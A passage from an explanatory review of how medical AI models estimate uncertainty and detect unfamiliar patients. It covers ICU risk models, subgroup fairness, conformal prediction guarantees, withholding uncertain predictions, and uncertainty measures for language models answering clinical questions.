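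- patients whom fixed criteria, such as age, exclude from the training data
- patients whom changeable criteria exclude, such as their current treatment
- patients with a new or rare disease

They should also ask clinicians whether the measurements that triggered a flag make medical sense, and check that the calculation is fast enough to use at the bedside.

The tests used a model from an Amsterdam hospital that predicts whether patients leaving intensive care will die or return within seven days. Doctors would use it only for patients about to leave, so anyone still several days from discharge is unfamiliar. The best detector of unfamiliar patients was a normalizing flow, a network that learns how probable each combination of measurements is. It identified patients four to five days from discharge almost perfectly. It also detected patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure,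 with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. These tests were fairly easy because such patients are much sicker than people about to go to an ordinary ward.

How well a detector works depends more on how different the unfamiliar patients are than on almost anything else. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on eICU and on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The "far" test trained a model on one database and tested it on patients from the other. The "near" tests split a single database, for example by training only on patients over 70 and testing on younger ones. The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors with MIMIC-IV as the training data. The confidence score comes from the model that predicts death, and low confidence counts as high uncertainty. The residual network and the transformer are more elaborate types of neural network.

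| Detector | Far: other database | Near: other care units | Near: aged 70 or under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance in a residual network | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Confidence score of a simple network | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Confidence score of a transformer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The simple network's score of 0.13 means that in 87% of pairs it was more confident about the patient from the other database than about the ordinary patient. The transformer had this problem to a lesser degree. Distance from the training data, measured on a network's internal numbers, worked far better than the network's confidence. But when the groups differed only in age, no detector did much better than chance in either database. The best score for ethnicity in eICU was 0.61.

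The normalizing flow, which did very well in Amsterdam, scored 0.32 on patients from other care units, although it scored perfectly in the far test on eICU. A hospital therefore cannot choose a detector based on another hospital's results.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider the far problem almost solved and the near problem open. The near problem matters more for a clinical flag, because a hospital usually knows when it has imported a model from elsewhere but may not notice a gradual change in its patients.

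### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has concentrated on networks designed to account for how far a patient is from the training data. The main example is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, which this section will call a distance-aware network. It combines spectral normalization with a final layer that gives higher uncertainty as that distance grows.

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* compared distance-aware networks with an ensemble of eight ordinary networks on the Boston records. Both predicted deaths equally well. The researchers then created unfamiliar patients by replacing some or all of a patient's measurements with those of other patients, so each value was realistic but the combination might not be. They set the uncertainty threshold to flag 30% of ordinary patients. At that threshold, the ensemble missed 33.7% of the altered patients and the distance-aware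 networks missed 22.3%.

That is an improvement, but the flag would still be hard to use. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are unfamiliar in this way. The distance-aware networks would flag about 78 of them, along with about 2,970 of the 9,900 ordinary patients, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. Some of the misses are understandable, since a record with only a few swapped heart rates is not very unusual. But the ensemble also missed a few records in which more than half of the entries were random numbers.

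A test on prostate cancer suggests that disagreement within an ensemble can even be higher when its predictions are better. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, used the records of 7,664 men from a US screening trial, 7% of whom died of prostate cancer within 13 years of diagnosis. They trained a distance-aware network, a Bayesian network and an ensemble of 500 networks to predict these deaths. All three had an AUROC of about 0.86 and almost perfect calibration. The researchers then ranked the men by epistemic uncertainty. Higher uncertainty went with worse predictions for the distance-aware network, as it should, but with better predictions for the other two.

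The explanation lies partly in the scale. Blattmann and colleagues measured disagreement in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, on which a 50% risk is 0 and a 99% risk is about 4.6. When a risk is near 0 or 100%, a large change in log-odds barely affects how well a network fits its training data, so training leaves the networks free to differ. By their approximation, the variance between networks is proportional to

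1 / (p × (1 − p)),

where p is the predicted risk. This is 4 at a risk of 50% and about 51 at a risk of 2%. Most of the men were at low risk and easy to predict, so the ensemble gave high epistemic uncertainty to many of the easiest cases. The entropy formula has the opposite bias, towards middling risks, so changing the scale replaces one distortion with another.

Men with little comparable data might also have been harder to predict for other reasons, which would make the distance-aware network look better than it was. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on artificial data in which the number of examples and the amount of noise varied independently. Only the distance-aware network's uncertainty closely followed the number of examples, while the uncertainty of the other two mostly followed the noise.

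Monte Carlo dropout did better in a test on records collected over time. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) proposes it as a "safety layer" that sends patients with the most uncertain predictions for human review. The researchers trained a network on Mexican COVID-19 records in quarterly batches. For each training period, they set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the uncertainty estimates and treated any later patient above it as possibly out-of-distribution.

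The network did better on patients below the uncertainty threshold than on the flagged patients above it, whichever periods were used for training and testing. The measure was macro-F1, an accuracy score in which rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Performance on patients below the threshold hardly changed over time, and the flagged patients accounted for most of the errors. The method is also easy to add because it doesn't require retraining the model.

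The flag's usefulness depends on how many patients it covers. The threshold flags 5% of patients in the training period, but that share can grow as later patients differ more from the training data. A flag that catches 60% of errors is valuable if it covers 10% of patients, but no better than choosing patients at random if it covers 60%. The flagged patients may also have been hard to predict rather than unfamiliar, because dropout's estimates of epistemic uncertainty tend to rise with aleatoric uncertainty too. This may not matter to a clinician who only wants to know when to look more closely.

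### New diseases

A disease that appeared after training is the clearest case for a flag, because the developers could not have included it in the data. Researchers have mostly simulated this by withholding patients with a known diagnosis from the training data. Ulmer and colleagues' results were close to chance for kidney failure, epilepsy and the other diagnoses they withheld. Meijerink and colleagues had found the same. The autoencoder beat their ensembles on sex, ethnicity and type of admission but had no clear advantage for new illnesses. The team concluded that unforeseen diseases might be especially hard for models that use hospital records.

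These simulations may be too pessimistic. Patients in intensive care often have several conditions, and a thyroid disorder may have little effect on someone's blood pressure or oxygen level. A serious new infection might change these measurements more.

Detectors trained on other patients can pick up a new disease, as Zadorozhny and colleagues found with COVID-19. They tested their detectors on 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19 from the same Amsterdam intensive care unit. The normalizing flow identified both groups with an AUROC above 0.90, and the autoencoders and PPCA identified the confirmed cases with AUROCs above 0.70.

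It is less clear what the detector responded to. The COVID-19 records came from a separate data collection set up during the pandemic, so differences in how staff recorded or treated patients could have contributed to its response. The flow was about as good at detecting patients with suspected COVID-19, some of whom may not have had the disease. It also picked out patients on ventilators, which many people with severe COVID-19 needed. A detector that responds to ventilated patients would have raised an alarm in 2020, but it might miss a new disease with milder or less typical effects.

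Zadorozhny and colleagues tested only separate detectors, so their result does not show whether a prediction model's uncertainty would have risen. The Mexican study measured a prediction model's uncertainty, but its network had learned from earlier COVID-19 patients, so the study tested changes during an epidemic rather than the arrival of a new disease.

The problem can be more serious with scans, because a diagnostic program has to choose from a fixed list of answers. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to classify brain MRI scans as healthy or Alzheimer's disease, then gave it scans of people with strokes or large brain tumours. Neither answer is right for these patients, so the only good response is to flag the scan. The researchers left out scans with damage outside the part of the brain that the network analysed, since no method could have detected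 it.

This was one of three sets of tests, which together used 14 datasets and 24 detectors. The others involved microscope images of tumours and video of gallbladder surgery. In each, the unfamiliar images ranged from ones with small changes, such as a different scanner or smoke in the surgeon's view, to images of a different part of the body. Detectors that do best on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images. Most of these detectors were developed on photographs, so a developer who picks the top detector from a standard ranking may get one that does poorly on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues also describe an earlier competition on brain and abdominal scans, in which performance varied so much between types of abnormality that no entry was robust enough for clinical use.

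### Why uncertainty fails far from the training data

Many models become more confident as a patient's measurements become more extreme. Suppose five models predict a patient's risk of death using lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock. Each calculates the log-odds of death as −3 plus a slope times the lactate level, with slopes of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The table shows their predictions at three lactate levels.

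| Lactate (mmol/L) | Lowest predicted risk | Highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 14% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 99.99% |

If a nurse types 20 instead of 2.0, all five models predict almost certain death, and their probabilities agree more closely than they do for the correct value. By both the confidence score and the ensemble's disagreement, this would look like one of the most reliable predictions in the hospital. The models' log-odds range from 5 to 9, but these all convert to probabilities above 0.99, so the difference is hard to see.

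Neural networks can draw more complicated curves than this, but the most common kind follows straight lines far from its training data, so the same thing happens. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a network divides all possible patients into regions, such as "likely to die" and "likely to survive", which extend indefinitely beyond the training data. Using several networks widens the uncertain strip along the border between regions, but predictions remain confident across most of each region. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a transformer's confidence grew in some directions away from the data and fell in others, which reduced the problem without removing it.

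This behaviour can be reasonable. Meijerink and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that risk rises with fever, and so predicts an extremely high risk for a recorded temperature of 100°C. The extrapolation makes sense, but the right response is to check the thermometer. They suggest that software could catch such values before they reach the model. A simple range check would catch an impossible temperature.

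Ensembles would still work if their members extrapolated differently, but Blattmann and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training makes them do so. Results from the anchored ensemble suggest that forcing members to differ helps. That ensemble was slightly worse at predicting deaths in the Boston data, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.85 for the standard one.

Distance-based detectors avoid the lactate problem because a value ten times too high is far from the training data, whatever risk it implies. In one test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied a single measurement in eICU by different factors. The Mahalanobis distance in a residual network had an AUROC of 0.74 when the factor was 10 and 0.91 when it was 1,000, while the AUROC of the same network's confidence score fell from 0.49 to 0.17.

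Distance from the training data does not help identify unfamiliar patients whose measurements are ordinary. Ulmer and colleagues plotted the planned admissions in eICU and found them scattered among the other patients, even though the two groups differed on average in many measurements. If Black and white patients in intensive care have similar ranges of blood pressure and blood chemistry, a detector that uses only those measurements cannot reliably detect that one group was missing from training.

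The network may also discard the information that would show a patient is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance on the network's internal numbers detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. The network did not need to learn anything that separates cats from dogs to tell a cat from a truck. Similarly, a network trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease may learn to measure how much the brain has shrunk and keep little information about the signs of a tumour.

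Li and colleagues consider this a flaw in the whole approach. Uncertainty measures whether the model is unsure which of its answers to give, and distance measures whether the network's internal numbers are unusual. Neither measures whether the patient comes from a different population. These methods therefore flag familiar images that are ambiguous and miss unfamiliar ones that resemble a known category. Ensembles and larger models did not solve the problem in their experiments.

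Choosing the right internal numbers improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. But the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so a developer would need to know in advance which kind to look for, which is a serious obstacle for new diseases.

Their argument applies most directly to diagnosis, where a patient may have a disease that is not on the model's list. Ulmer and colleagues note that a model that predicts death or survival already covers every possible outcome. For such a model, a patient's unfamiliarity is only indirect evidence about whether the predicted risk is still accurate.

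Distance-aware networks keep more, but not all, of the relevant information. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, they detected every unfamiliar point in simple artificial examples but missed more than a fifth of the altered hospital records. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that the records are repetitive, so swapping one normal heart rate for another changes little. Another is that the transformer that processed the records contains steps that do not preserve distance, including one that averages over everything in a patient's record.

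### Unfamiliar patients and wrong predictions

Most of these tests measure how well a detector identifies unusual patients, but a doctor needs to know whether the prediction is wrong. A prediction for an unusual patient can still be right. When Ulmer and colleagues trained on one of their two databases and tested on the other, the autoencoder and PPCA were the best at identifying patients from the second database. Yet the models predicted deaths about as well in that database as in the first. A hospital that had hidden every flagged prediction would have lost useful advice and avoided few errors.

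An unusual patient's outcome can be easier to predict than a typical patient's. Meijerink and colleagues tried discarding predictions for the patients whose records the autoencoder reconstructed least accurately. The model's AUROC on the remaining patients fell slightly, probably because the discarded group included people so ill that their deaths were easy to predict. The researchers do not think this rules out flagging such patients, since clinicians can recognise the obvious cases without a model.

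Conversely, a detector can miss an unfamiliar group without doing harm. Meijerink and colleagues' ensemble had lower uncertainty for planned admissions than for ordinary patients, even though its training data included no planned admissions. This usually counts as a failure, but the ensemble's predictions for these patients were very good. For emergency admissions, its predictions were worse and its uncertainty was higher. On this evidence, ensembles are poor at detecting unfamiliar groups but reasonably good at detecting the groups for which they predict badly, which Meijerink and colleagues consider more important.

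Ulmer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about emergency admissions in the same Boston database. Their models' AUROC for predicting deaths in this group was only 0.71 to 0.74, and their uncertainty measures were barely better than chance at identifying the group, so the models would have given poor predictions with confidence. The two studies used different inputs, and Meijerink and colleagues had given deaths extra weight in training, which affects who receives middling predictions. Either difference might explain the conflict. A developer who relies on an ensemble to warn about a missing group would have to test that particular ensemble, which requires records from the missing group.

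Such conflicts would be easier to resolve if researchers measured, on the same patients, how much a change harms the predictions and how easily a detector can identify it. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this in cancer survival prediction. It divides the scans in four prediction tasks by scanner settings, so that researchers can compare the two measurements when the settings change.

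## Tests on patient groups with little data

Leaving a whole group out of the training data is an extreme test. More often a group is present but rare, as Asian and Pacific Islander people were in the sample behind PREVENT. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) suggests that high epistemic uncertainty on a suitable test set could reveal that the training data probably contained too few patients like those in the test set. This works only if uncertainty rises for the groups that a model has learned badly, not just for those that are rare.

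### Race and scanner in mammography

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, tested the idea on about 108,000 mammograms from 33 clinics. Their network sorted the images into four grades of breast density. They used Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs per image and compared four measures of uncertainty. The table shows 1 minus the confidence score and the variance between runs, which is the closest of the four measures to epistemic uncertainty. Kappa measures agreement with the radiologists' grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

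| Group | Share of data | Kappa | Variance between runs (thousandths) | 1 − confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 3.5 | 0.287 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 3.9 | 0.292 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 4.3 | 0.285 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 3.5 | 0.296 |
| Senograph scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 | 3.4 | 0.280 |
| Senoscan scanner | 36.4% | 0.641 | 3.7 | 0.304 |
| ADS scanner | 5.4% | 0.599 | 3.2 | 0.272 |
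| Other scanners | 2.5% | 0.551 | 5.9 | 0.270 |

The researchers found no significant link between uncertainty and race, and a moderate link with how rare a scanner was. The lack of a link with race is not necessarily a failure, because if dense tissue looks much the same in every racial group, the network can learn to grade an Asian patient's mammogram from white patients' images. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that the amount of training data from a group is sometimes crucial to a model's performance for that group and sometimes makes no difference. Developers can predict whether it will matter by checking how clearly the model's internal numbers separate the groups.

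The results for scanners are more worrying, because variance was highest for the "other" scanners, where the network did worst, but lowest for the ADS scanner, where the network did second worst. The confidence score was even less helpful, since the network's average confidence was highest for these two groups.

### When developers try to make a model fairer

Developers usually try to fix a model that does worse for one group, and the fix can change the model's uncertainty estimates too. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, studied this with networks trained for three tasks: diagnosing skin lesions in people over and under 60, outlining large and small brain tumours, and predicting cognitive test scores from brain scans of people over and under 70.

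The study compared ordinary training with two fairness methods. Balancing discards images from the larger group until both groups are the same size. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps all the images but gives more weight to the group on which the network does worse. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers trained three networks and ran each 20 times with dropout. They then removed the most uncertain predictions step by step. If the uncertainty estimates are good for both groups, the remaining predictions should become more accurate and the gap between the groups should shrink.

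On skin lesions, balancing reduced the initial gap in accuracy between patient groups from 1.9 percentage points with ordinary training to 0.6. For melanoma, it reduced the gap from 10.5 points to 0.7. But the overall gap then grew as the researchers removed uncertain predictions, so the network's remaining, confident errors fell more heavily on one group.

For brain tumours, balancing the training set left 60 of its 198 scans. On a 100-point measure of how well the network outlined one part of the tumour, the score fell from 82 to 74 for large tumours and from 56 to 49 for small ones, so the gap stayed at about 25 points. Group DRO worked best for predicting cognitive scores, where it reduced the gap between groups, and removing uncertain predictions reduced it further. Group DRO did not consistently reduce the gap for skin lesions.

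Balancing may have made the uncertainty estimates worse only because it left less training data. Mehta and colleagues measured total uncertainty, so their results don't show how balancing affected the epistemic part. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model that is equally accurate across groups also has equally good uncertainty estimates for them. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) argues that the two are independent and proposes equal uncertainty as a separate test of fairness.

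### Plentiful data with biased labels

A group can also get poor predictions when it has plenty of training data, if the labels are consistently wrong. Suppose 40% of the people in a group have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only half of those cases. The records then show a rate of 20%, and a model trained on them will predict about 20%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28% with 100 such patients and from about 19% to 21% with 10,000, so more data lowers the model's uncertainty but leaves its prediction at about half the true rate.

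The members of an ensemble would share this error, so their disagreement would not reveal it. Total uncertainty would not reveal it in this example either. The predicted risk of 20% has an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for the true risk of 40%, so the undiagnosed group looks more predictable than it is.

According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a widely used American program for allocating extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Correcting the proxy substantially increased the share of Black patients whom the program identified for extra help, which more records of the same kind would not have done.

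The same review reports that programs reading chest X-rays miss disease more often in Black, Hispanic and poorer patients. That finding is harder to interpret, because nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model if the test labels are also biased. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) points out that software extracted the labels in these datasets from radiologists' reports, with many errors.

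Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this difficulty by adding the bias themselves. They trained networks to separate dense from non-dense mammograms, using about 192,000 images. In one group at a time, they relabelled as non-dense 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. Each group was either the images from one maker's scanners, which a network could tell apart from the other images perfectly, or a random third of the images, which it could not tell apart at all.

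The table shows how often the network identified truly dense images in the affected group as dense. The last two columns differ in which labels the researchers used to set the network's threshold for calling an image dense.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and threshold data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
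| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the wrong labels affected a small scanner group, the damage stayed mostly within that group. The network could recognise the scanner, so it learned a separate, wrong rule for it. It could not do this for the random third, so the correct labels elsewhere largely outweighed the wrong ones. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports a similar pattern. When a quarter of the sick patients in one group were mislabelled, accuracy fell significantly only where a network could easily tell the groups apart.

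The drop to 51.8% for Hologic comes from the threshold. The researchers set it so that the network would classify 10% of the images labelled non-dense as dense. When some of those images really are dense, classifying them correctly counts as a false alarm, and the threshold has to rise to keep the rate at 10%. A hospital that tunes a model on its own biased records can therefore make the model much worse without noticing.

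Stanley and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, but theory suggests what they might have found. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman show that an ensemble's systematic errors inflate its aleatoric estimate instead of its epistemic one. Their example is a curve that the networks fit too smoothly, but conflicting labels could have a similar effect. If three in ten clearly dense images are mislabeled, the network will learn a probability of about 70% that such an image is dense, when it should be nearly certain. A flag based on total uncertainty might then appear, but it would wrongly suggest that the image is ambiguous, when the problem is in the labels.

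Developers need other tools to find such errors. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) estimated how much each training image affects a model's predictions. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels for one class of chest X-ray, the mislabelled images consistently had more influence than the others. Flipped labels are a simpler error than the underdiagnosis of one group, and the method checks training data rather than warning a doctor about a patient.

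### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some recent fairness work uses conformal prediction instead of dropout. For example, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) applies it to a large skin-lesion model to compare patient groups. But the method's guarantee, like calibration, is an average, so it can hide failures in one group.

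Suppose a clinic wants its sets of possible diagnoses to contain the right one 90% of the time, and it sees 20,000 patients. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 17,385 of 19,000 patients (91.5%), but for only 615 of the other 1,000 (61.5%), who belong to a rare group. The total is 18,000, or exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets for the rare group miss the right diagnosis more than four times as often. It would still hold if every set for the rare group were wrong, as long as at least 94.8% of the other sets were right.

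Ideally, the guarantee would apply to each patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why this is impossible without further assumptions. The data may contain nobody with a patient's exact age, history and test results, and outcomes for people who match exactly could differ sharply from outcomes for people who are only similar. When the prediction is a quantity, such as a change in blood pressure, the predicted range would have to be infinitely wide to meet the guarantee for each patient.

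Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. The simplest way to meet it is to assume that all the misses fall in one such group. The overall miss rate can then be at most 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so every patient gets a 99.5% range, which is usually far too wide to be useful. They proved that no method can do much better.

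A guarantee for each group is possible if the developer names the groups in advance. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) train one model on all groups but calibrate its prediction ranges separately for each one. Groups that the model predicts badly get wider ranges, which are a visible warning and a reason to collect more data.

This requires more calibration patients, because the minimum of 19 for a 95% rate now applies to each group. If a hospital divides its patients by sex, five age bands, four ethnic groups and two types of scanner, it has 80 groups and needs at least 1,520 calibration patients. If the rarest group makes up 0.5% of the total, the hospital needs about 3,800 to expect 19 from that group. Even then, the width of the group's ranges depends on the single worst prediction among those 19.

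In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) test forecasts for patient groups with little data. They forecast brain measurements and cognitive scores up to four years ahead for 400 people in one Alzheimer's study and 658 in another. A forecast counted as correct only if all of a patient's measured values fell within the predicted ranges. The table shows results from one model in the smaller study, where the target was for 95% of forecasts to be correct. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

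| Group | Test visits | One calibration for everyone | Separate calibration | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Non-white | 81 | 100% | 82.7% | 97.5% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Low score on a memory and thinking test | 45 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| More severe dementia | 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

Calibrating each group separately gave much worse results for the small groups. In theory, a group too small to reach the target coverage should get an infinitely wide range. The researchers considered that useless to a doctor, so they used the largest error seen in the group instead, which gives a coverage of n/(n + 1) for n patients, or 80% for four patients.

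Across both studies, two models and two target rates, separate calibration fell short of the target for 71% of the high-risk groups, and a single calibration fell short for 44%. At least one of the two fell short in 57 of 68 cases. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 to the single calibration, which does not match its detailed results. The single calibration fell short mostly for patients with high genetic risk or severe disease, by 6.1 points on average. Its shortfall for groups defined by sex, age, education and race averaged zero, although it was about 5 points for people over 80 and up to 9 for less educated people.

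More data would not have helped many of the patients with severe disease. The model makes large errors more often for them than for other people, so ranges set for the whole population are too narrow for them. The repair calibrates each group separately but rotates which patients train the model, so that most can also be used for calibration. This raised a typical group from about 17 calibration visits to 78. The repair also never makes a group's ranges narrower than everyone else's. It widened the ranges, by a factor of 1.6 for the patients with severe dementia in the table. Coverage stayed near 91% for people with both severe dementia and APOE4, a group with about 12 calibration visits.

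All this requires a hospital to know which groups matter and to record who belongs to them. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) instead groups patients whose predictions show similar patterns of uncertainty. Part of the motivation was that earlier methods for small groups often produced much larger prediction sets, which give a doctor less information.

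Larger sets may also undo the fairness they are meant to provide. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people made decisions with the help of prediction sets. Sets with equal coverage for each group led to more unequal decisions than sets with coverage guaranteed only on average. The paper proposes making the sets equally long across groups instead. In medicine, though, a group whose disease is hard to diagnose could then get short lists that omit the right answer more often.

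### Who loses when software withholds predictions

Withholding uncertain predictions can deprive a rare group of a tool's benefit if the group's predictions are often uncertain. Suppose a tool helps doctors find 10 extra cancers per 1,000 patients whose results it shows. If it withholds 5% of results in a common group and 40% in a rare one, doctors find 9.5 extra cancers per 1,000 patients in the common group and 6 in the rare one. The loss is smaller if the withheld results would have been wrong, or if doctors look more carefully at those patients.

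Withholding uncertain predictions can also make accuracy on the rest less equal across patient groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays. The medical task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

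As the researchers withheld more of the least confident predictions, average accuracy rose on every dataset. For the group of X-ray patients with the lowest accuracy, it rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others. In a language task, withholding half the predictions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Results were similar when the researchers used Monte Carlo dropout instead of the confidence score.

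An invented example shows how this can happen. In a common group of 100 patients, the network is right for 28 of the 40 least confident predictions and 58 of the other 60. Withholding those 40 predictions raises accuracy from 86% to 97%. In a rare group of 100, the network is right for 24 of the 40 least confident predictions and 33 of the other 60, because it makes high-confidence errors whenever the tube is missing. Withholding the 40 lowers accuracy from 57% to 55%, and the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 29 points to 42.

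When Lu and colleagues raised the share of withheld mammograms from 1% to 25%, the overall kappa improved from 0.646 to 0.682. However, the average gap between racial groups grew from 0.041 to 0.059 when they used the confidence score, and from 0.037 to 0.047 when they used the variance between runs. The gap between scanners also grew with the confidence score, but fell from 0.061 to 0.040 with the variance. Overall performance was similar for all the measures, but the choice of measure affected who benefited.

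One response is to make the model similarly accurate across groups before withholding any predictions. Jones and colleagues did this by training their networks with group DRO, and withholding predictions then helped the worst-off group on every dataset. Group DRO requires group labels during training, and the mixed results of Mehta and colleagues suggest that it will not work for every medical task.

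Other papers propose changing the rule for withholding predictions. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that withholds predictions that look discriminatory as well as uncertain ones. On data about criminal reoffending, it reduced the differences in error rates between demographic groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes withholding a yes-or-no prediction only when there is enough evidence to reject both answers for a group. A small group rarely provides that much evidence, so the tool usually still gives predictions for its members. This is almost the reverse of an epistemic uncertainty flag, since it lets the software answer in the cases where it has the least data. Whether that is fairer to the patients depends on how often those answers are right.

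## Tests on language models that answer clinical questions

The models in the tests described so far estimate a risk, choose from a fixed list or outline something on a scan. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a doctor can ask it almost anything.

A language model can divide its probability among many wordings of the same diagnosis, such as "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a blood clot in the lung", without being uncertain about the diagnosis itself. It is also hard to tell which questions are out-of-distribution. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) notes that models like ChatGPT learn from a vast body of text whose sources nobody can trace. Outside researchers therefore cannot leave a group of patients out of the training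 data or measure how far a patient is from it.

Companies may also hide the probabilities a model calculates as it writes. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one experiment in *Knowing When to Abstain*. Atf and colleagues suggest using an open model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, as a stand-in for a closed one, but the two may have different gaps in their knowledge.

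### Measures for generated text

The simplest measure is stated confidence, where the user asks the model to give a number, such as 85%, along with its answer. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it need not match how often the model is right.

Token probability can serve as a confidence score, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes each one. If the model answers C to a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it assigned to "C". For a longer answer, researchers often average over all the tokens, which mixes uncertainty about the diagnosis with uncertainty about the wording.

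Another approach is to ask the same question several times. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so their answers can differ. The share of answers that match the most common one measures agreement. Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers but groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a doctor asks ten times what is causing a patient's breathlessness. Six answers mean pulmonary embolism, in various wordings, three mean pneumonia and one means heart failure. The semantic entropy is

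−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.3 bits.

If all ten answers meant pulmonary embolism, the entropy over their meanings would be zero. Counting ten different wordings as ten different answers would give 3.3 bits, whether or not the answers meant the same thing.

This version needs only the answers, while the original also uses token probabilities. Both work less well for long answers. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that longer responses tend to fall into more groups. When nearly every answer forms its own group, the entropy is about the same for every question and no longer helps identify errors.

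One can also ask several different models the same question. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures how much the meaning of the answers differs between models of similar size. It adds this to the variation within each model to get a total, much as the ensemble formulas do.

Conformal methods turn any of these scores into a rule with a target success rate. For multiple-choice questions, the rule produces a set of options. For free text, conformal filtering splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using past answers that experts have checked, so that about 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claim. This rate has the same limits as other conformal guarantees.

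Of these measures, only disagreement between models specifically targets epistemic uncertainty. Stated confidence and token probability mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and conformal methods reflect whatever their underlying score measures. Researchers disagree about what variation between repeated answers shows. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, and the ensemble formulas would classify it that way too, because all the answers come from one model. In practice, however, semantic entropy also mixes the two kinds. If a doctor asks for the dose of a rare drug that hardly appears in the training data, the model may give a different dose each time, even though there is one right answer and more data would have supplied it.

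### Separating right answers from wrong ones

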